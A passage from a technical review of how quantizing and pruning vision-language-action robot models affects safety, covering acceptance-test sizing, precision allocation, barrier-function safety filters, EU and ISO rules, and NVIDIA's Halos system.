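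Liu and Thapa Magar simulated the delay and didn't compress the model. Still, some 4-bit models ran slower than their originals on the Jetson Thor, and such a model could pass a test with a well-placed camera but fail badly after someone knocks the camera. A faster version might improve safety most in the same situation. An engineer who tests latency and unfamiliar conditions separately would miss both effects.

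### How many episodes an acceptance test needs

As the success-rate comparisons showed, a small test can easily show "no significant difference" between a compressed model and its original. In an acceptance test, the compressed version instead passes only if the data rule out a rise larger than the limit.

Suppose the original is unsafe in 20% of episodes, the designer allows a rise of 2 points, and a version that is exactly 2 points worse should pass no more than 5% of the time. The designer also wants a version that is no worse than the original to pass 80% of the time. The number of episodes for each version is then

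$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.2\times 0.8}{0.02^2}\approx 4{,}950$$

The two numbers in the first bracket are the standard normal values for the 5% and the 80%. At one attempt per minute on a physical robot, testing both versions would take 165 hours. Halving the allowed rise to 1 point would quadruple the time.

With 4,950 episodes each, a version passes if its measured rise is below about 0.7 points, because the margin of error takes up the rest of the allowance. A version that is truly 1 point worse is within the limit but would fail about two times in three. For such versions to pass more often, the manufacturer has to run more episodes.

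Pairing, described earlier, can make the test much smaller. If $d$ is the share of starting positions from which exactly one version is unsafe, the number of pairs is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,d}{0.02^2}$$

Two unrelated runs at 20% would disagree 32% of the time, which again requires 4,950 pairs. If the versions disagree on only 10% of starts, about 1,550 pairs are enough.

To keep $d$ low, the runs should differ only in what the engineer changed. Liu and Thapa Magar reset the random number generator before every run of the model, using a fixed seed and the step number, so every condition received the same random numbers. This works less well for heavily compressed models, whose paths soon diverge from the original's, and on physical robots, where nobody can put every object back exactly where it was.

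Even a large test can mislead developers if they try many versions and keep whichever passes. If ten versions are each exactly 2 points worse and the tests are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A final test on new starting positions would catch most of these false passes. Developers can also be misled if they compare each version only with the one before it. Five updates, each within its 2-point allowance, could take a robot from 20% unsafe episodes to 30%, so the baseline should stay fixed.

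### Keeping precision where it affects movement

If a compressed model fails such a test, the designer can give some layers more bits, as several of the quantizers described earlier do. Akbari and colleagues choose the precision in ActQuant as follows:

1. They run the model on recorded demonstrations and save the backbone's input $X$, each weight matrix's output $Z$ and the demonstrator's action $Y$.
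2. They score each matrix by how strongly its output depends on the right action, minus how much it merely repeats the input: $S=\lambda_1\,\text{HSIC}(Z,Y)-\lambda_2\,\text{HSIC}(X,Z)$. HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence, and the two $\lambda$ values balance the terms.
3. They start every matrix at the lowest precision and repeatedly upgrade whichever one gives the largest drop in predicted error per extra bit, until the memory budget runs out.
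4. They adjust the scale of each block of weights to protect those that most affect the action.

The method assumes that each extra bit cuts a matrix's squared error to a quarter. It adds up the predicted errors within each layer and squares each layer's total, which prevents it from making one layer very inaccurate to save bits in many others. If two equal-sized matrices in different layers have scores of 8 and 1, upgrading the first from 2 bits to 3 reduces the squared total 64 times as much as the same upgrade to the second.

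The evidence for this kind of allocation is strongest below 4 bits, because QVLA's gains at 4 bits didn't hold up. For safety, the choice of demonstrations matters as much as the scoring formula. If nobody reaches across the table in the demonstrations, a matrix that mainly helps the model detect a hand could get a low score and therefore few bits. A designer could add demonstrations in which the right action is to stop.

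### Spending more computation at delicate moments

An engineer can also vary the amount of computation during a task. *Complementary Future Token Pruning for World Action Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a model that predicts future camera frames along with the robot's movements. The paper's method, CF-Prune, discards some of the tokens for those future frames. At the first denoising step, it checks whether the model's attention is concentrated near the gripper, which it uses as a sign of delicate work. If so, it prunes nothing.

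On 120 simulated tasks with ten attempts each, the unpruned model succeeded 36.5% of the time. Success was 35.3% when 35% of the tokens were pruned at every run, and 37.8% when pruning was skipped during delicate moments. That 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. The delicate moments made up 31.4% of the runs, and the model was still 1.23 times as fast on average. In a second set of tasks, at 50% pruning, successful drives through a kitchen fell from 38 to 18 per 100 attempts, while results on the three object-handling tasks stayed about level or improved. A signal based on the gripper may be a poor guide to when a moving robot needs to look carefully.

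*ElegantVLA* (2026) describes a similar scheme for VLAs. It reuses earlier results while the arm carries something steadily and recomputes everything for grasping, insertion and placement. Both schemes save computation on the long movements between objects. These movements are less delicate, but they are often when the arm moves fastest and is most dangerous to a person reaching in. If the robot can detect people, a designer could make it switch to full computation whenever someone is near.

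*DyQ-VLA* applies the idea of a limit at every run of the model. The weights stay at 4 bits, and the software picks the fastest activation precision $b$ that satisfies

$$\max_{d}\ \frac{s_d\,\bigl(E_d(b)+r_d\bigr)}{\tau_d}\le 1$$

Here $d$ stands for displacement or rotation, $E_d(b)$ is the error measured in advance at precision $b$, $r_d$ is the error left over from earlier steps, $\tau_d$ is the allowed error, and $s_d$ estimates how strongly the model is reacting to errors at that moment. Suppose 4-bit activations use 80% of the allowed error when $s_d=1$ and $r_d=0$. If $s_d$ doubles, they would use 160%, so the software switches to 8 bits.

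The allowed error is based on the errors of a reference version of the model, not on the distance to the nearest glass, so meeting it limits the model's inaccuracy without limiting the harm an error can do. Changing precision also makes the model's running time vary, so a calculation of stopping distance must use the running time of the slowest setting.

### Safety training after compression

Repairs such as GLUESTICK and closed-loop calibration make a compressed model behave more like the original, including any unsafe behavior. To make it safer than the original, engineers have to train it for safety directly. Fan and colleagues, for example, train on pairs of successful attempts at a task, one safe and one unsafe.

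*Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) describes another, in which a safeguard corrects the model's movements during training and the model learns from the corrections. The trained $\pi_{0.5}$ moved a bottle past a stationary obstacle in 30 simulated episodes without an unsafe step, and its motion became smoother. Blocking the learning signal from the safeguard lowered both success and smoothness. Thirty episodes without an unsafe step are still consistent with a true rate of up to 9.5% unsafe episodes, and neither team compressed its model. The safest order is probably to compress first and train afterwards, because later rounding could undo some of what the model learned. But retraining can also weaken refusals and disrupt failure detectors, so engineers would have to check both again.

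### Filtering unsafe commands

All these methods leave safety dependent on the VLA. A filter instead checks each command just before the motors receive it. The common design uses a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ computed from the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter enforces

$$\dot h(x)\ge-\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

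where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robot may approach the boundary, but more slowly the closer it gets, and at the boundary it can't approach at all.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built such a filter for VLAs, called AEGIS. A vision-language model first names the object that the arm is most likely to hit. Other software locates it with depth cameras and wraps it in an ellipsoid, and a second ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The gap between the two is $h$, and $\alpha(h)=10h$. With a gap of 10 centimetres, the gripper may close in at up to 1 metre per second, and with a gap of 2 centimetres at up to 0.2. The filter then issues the command $u$ closest to the VLA's own:

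$$\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-10h$$

If the VLA outputs a command to move at 0.5 metres per second straight towards a milk carton 2 centimetres away, the filter reduces the speed to 0.2 metres per second. It leaves safe commands unchanged.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. In 1,600 attempts, $\pi_{0.5}$ avoided collisions 17.1% of the time without AEGIS and 68.9% with it. Its success rate also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because it knocked obstacles into its own path less often. The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step on a desktop graphics card, about one forty-seventh of the time the VLA took.

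Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, retested AEGIS alongside their own filter, which maps all the occupied space around the robot and protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The figures are percentages of 1,600 attempts:

| Version | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | 23.1 | 49.1 | 18.3 |
| With AEGIS | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
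| With VLPSA | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 |

In this retest, the researchers told AEGIS which object was the obstacle, so its remaining collisions didn't come from misidentifying it. Protecting the held object accounted for much of VLPSA's advantage, and without that protection the collision-free rate was 76.7%. But VLPSA also lowered success on tasks that vary the object to pick up, from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because the filter kept the arm away from an object the VLA was trying to grasp.

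These gains are far larger than any effect of moderate compression in the studies so far, and this kind of filter applies the same inequality to a 4-bit model as to a 16-bit one. No one appears to have tested such a filter with a compressed model. The combination is worth testing because Hu and colleagues found that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the VLA behaved erratically. In Bukhari and colleagues' tests, quantized models also lost the most performance in unfamiliar conditions.

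Some filters depend more on the VLA. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier into the denoising process and reports 82.8% collision avoidance with 81.6% success on SafeLIBERO. Cutting the number of denoising steps would change this safeguard as well as the model. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA's attention, which compression can shift. This filter stops the robot if no safe command exists.

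Filters also take time and computing power. Li and colleagues warn in their survey of VLA safety that a correct intervention can come too late to help. Wilkinson and colleagues timed their map and filter at 8.5 milliseconds per update, but they used an RTX 4090, which draws far more power than a Jetson. On a robot whose model had to be compressed to fit, the filter competes with the model for memory and processor time. Shrinking the vision model that AEGIS uses to name obstacles could also make the safeguard itself worse.

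### Hazards that a filter can't see

A barrier protects only against the hazards that its function $h$ describes. Wilkinson and colleagues say their filter doesn't cover obstacles that no sensor has observed, objects that slip in the gripper, or obstacles that move faster than the map can update or the arm can dodge. The filter also can't stop the gripper from crushing its target, because it has to remove the target from its map to let the gripper touch it.

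Other hazards can't yet be detected from the shape of the scene. In *Predictive Semantic Safety*, Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026) simulated a four-legged robot near fixtures that fall and supports that give way. A barrier filter that used only the current positions of obstacles kept 43.3% of episodes safe. Adding a vision-language model to predict what would fall and when raised this to 99.3%.

Harm can also depend on what the objects are. A geometric filter would allow a robot to hold a full glass 10 centimetres above a laptop. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to find such dangerous pairs and mark the space where one object mustn't go relative to the other. The method first decides whether to reject the task altogether. Both safeguards rely on a large model,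 so compressing that model could weaken them.

Filters that learn safety from camera images could in principle cover more kinds of harm, but so far they are unreliable. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the versions that used images and written rules still had collision rates of 46% to 72% on two tasks.

### What the rules require when a model changes

ISO 10218, ISO 13482, the EU Machinery Regulation and the EU AI Act don't mention quantization or pruning. They cover compressed models through general concepts such as "safety function" and "substantial modification".

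| Text | What it covers | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and the installations they work in | Current edition 2025, voluntary |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | First edition 2014, voluntary; ISO has been working on a revision for service robots |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) 2024/1689 | AI systems in the EU, including some in machinery | The 2024 text sets 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in regulated products |
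| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, issue 2 | Machine learning in aviation | March 2024, guidance only |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the Act's dates need checking.

Under ISO 10218, the effect of compression depends mainly on whether the model performs a safety function. If a laser scanner stops the robot, compressing the VLA doesn't change the scanner's rating, although the risk assessment still has to describe the robot as it will run. If the robot stops because the VLA detected a person, compression changes the safety function, and the manufacturer has to show again that the function is reliable enough. Home robots fall outside ISO 10218-2. ISO 13482 covers some of them and also starts from a risk assessment of the complete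 robot.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that compresses a robot's model before sale has to assess the compressed product. After the sale, a software change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain new protective measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A factory that quantizes its robot's model and causes a few more dropped parts probably hasn't made one if the existing fence still protects everyone.

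The Regulation requires outside assessors to examine machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. It is debatable whether a model with frozen weights is one of these systems. The Regulation also requires a record, kept for five years, of the versions of safety software installed after sale. This record would help an investigator find the exact compressed file, but only if the VLA counts as safety software.

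The AI Act's 2024 text defines a safety component more broadly, including parts whose failure endangers people or property, so a VLA could qualify even if a scanner stops the robot. However, the high-risk duties apply only if the product also needs an outside assessment under the law that covers it. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a change that the provider didn't foresee in the first one and that affects compliance, for example with the accuracy and robustness requirements. Providers therefore have a reason to test their 8-bit and 4-bit versions at the start, along with the original.

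EASA's guidance deals with compression most directly, because it separates the trained model from the version that runs on the aircraft. The applicant has to verify that converting or optimising the model hasn't harmed the properties it showed before. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on turning its guidance into formal specifications. None of this binds robot-arm makers, but it shows that a safety regulator can ask for evidence for each transformation without banning any.

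### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA, whose Jetson boards run many of the compressed models described earlier, also sells Halos for Robotics, a system that keeps safety functions separate from the AI. It launched the system on 22 June 2026, with the humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics as the first user, according to *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026).

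The hardware, IGX Thor, combines an AI processor with what NVIDIA calls a safety island, a smaller processor with its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA's product brief also describes a separate microcontroller on the carrier board that watches for faults and triggers a safe response. If a compressed VLA crashes or overloads the main processor, the safety island should still be able to stop the robot.

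One of the Halos designs uses cameras mounted around a building. An AI program tracks people and vehicles, a monitor checks for blocked cameras and images unlike the training data, and another program discards reports that arrive too late. Simple fixed logic on the safety island then decides whether to stop the robot, slow it or let it continue. In NVIDIA's example, an autonomous forklift loads a trailer so narrow that the forklift's sensors keep mistaking the walls and cargo for obstacles. The system switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions when the cameras show that the loading area is empty, and switches them back on when someone enters or the images become unreliable.

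This gets more work out of the forklift, but it makes workers' safety depend partly on the AI camera system. The forklift's own sensors may be off when the camera model misses a worker. Quantizing the camera model would therefore require a full safety test, even though quantizing the model that drives the forklift might not. The monitor for unfamiliar images helps with darkness or steam, but not when the model fails to detect someone in a familiar scene.

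NVIDIA's inspection lab checks how partners have built Halos into their products, and an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland then certifies the whole system. The lab is accredited, but NVIDIA also sells the parts that the lab inspects. NVIDIA's launch post doesn't specify which inspections a partner has to repeat after compressing a model.

### Whether every compressed version needs a new test

Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, argue that compressing a model after verification invalidates its statistical guarantees. They instead trained networks that were small from the start, needing only 0.5 to 7.5 kB of memory to balance a pole or fly a quadrotor, and tested each one on randomly sampled starting states and disturbances. They added any failures to the training set and repeated the process until a network passed. A guarantee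 from such a test applies only to the exact weights that passed, so although a rounded copy may be just as safe, the test doesn't prove that it is.

Results from earlier sections support the same conclusion. A model that passes a test at 8 bits and at 3 bits may still fail it at 4, changing only the software can alter the robot's movements, and neither success rates nor perplexity reliably predicts safety.

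One argument against retesting is that the independent stop works the same at any precision, so the effort might do more good elsewhere. Four precisions on three onboard computers make twelve versions, which would need about 59,400 unpaired episodes, not counting those for the original. A company facing that much testing might put off an update that fixes a known fault. The amount of testing is a weaker objection in simulation than on physical robots, since Bukhari and colleagues ran three times as many simulated episodes for a single study.

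The argument from independence also assumes that the protective layer almost never fails, however often the robot needs it. Suppose a VLA issues ten dangerous commands a day and the filter misses one in a thousand. On average, one gets through every 100 days. If compression doubles the number of dangerous commands, one gets through every 50 days, even though the filter is as good as before. SafeLIBERO is deliberately crowded, but VLPSA's best result there still left collisions in 8.8% of attempts, so current filters are far from making the VLA's behaviour irrelevant.

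Interventions by the filter are much more common than accidents, so engineers who counted them could detect a clear rise after compression in far fewer test episodes. They would still need separate tests for hazards the filter can't detect. For a fenced factory arm with a certified scanner, those tests might cover only dropped objects, excessive force and damage to the workpiece. A home robot that relies on its own model to detect a child would need the full set of tests for every version of the model.
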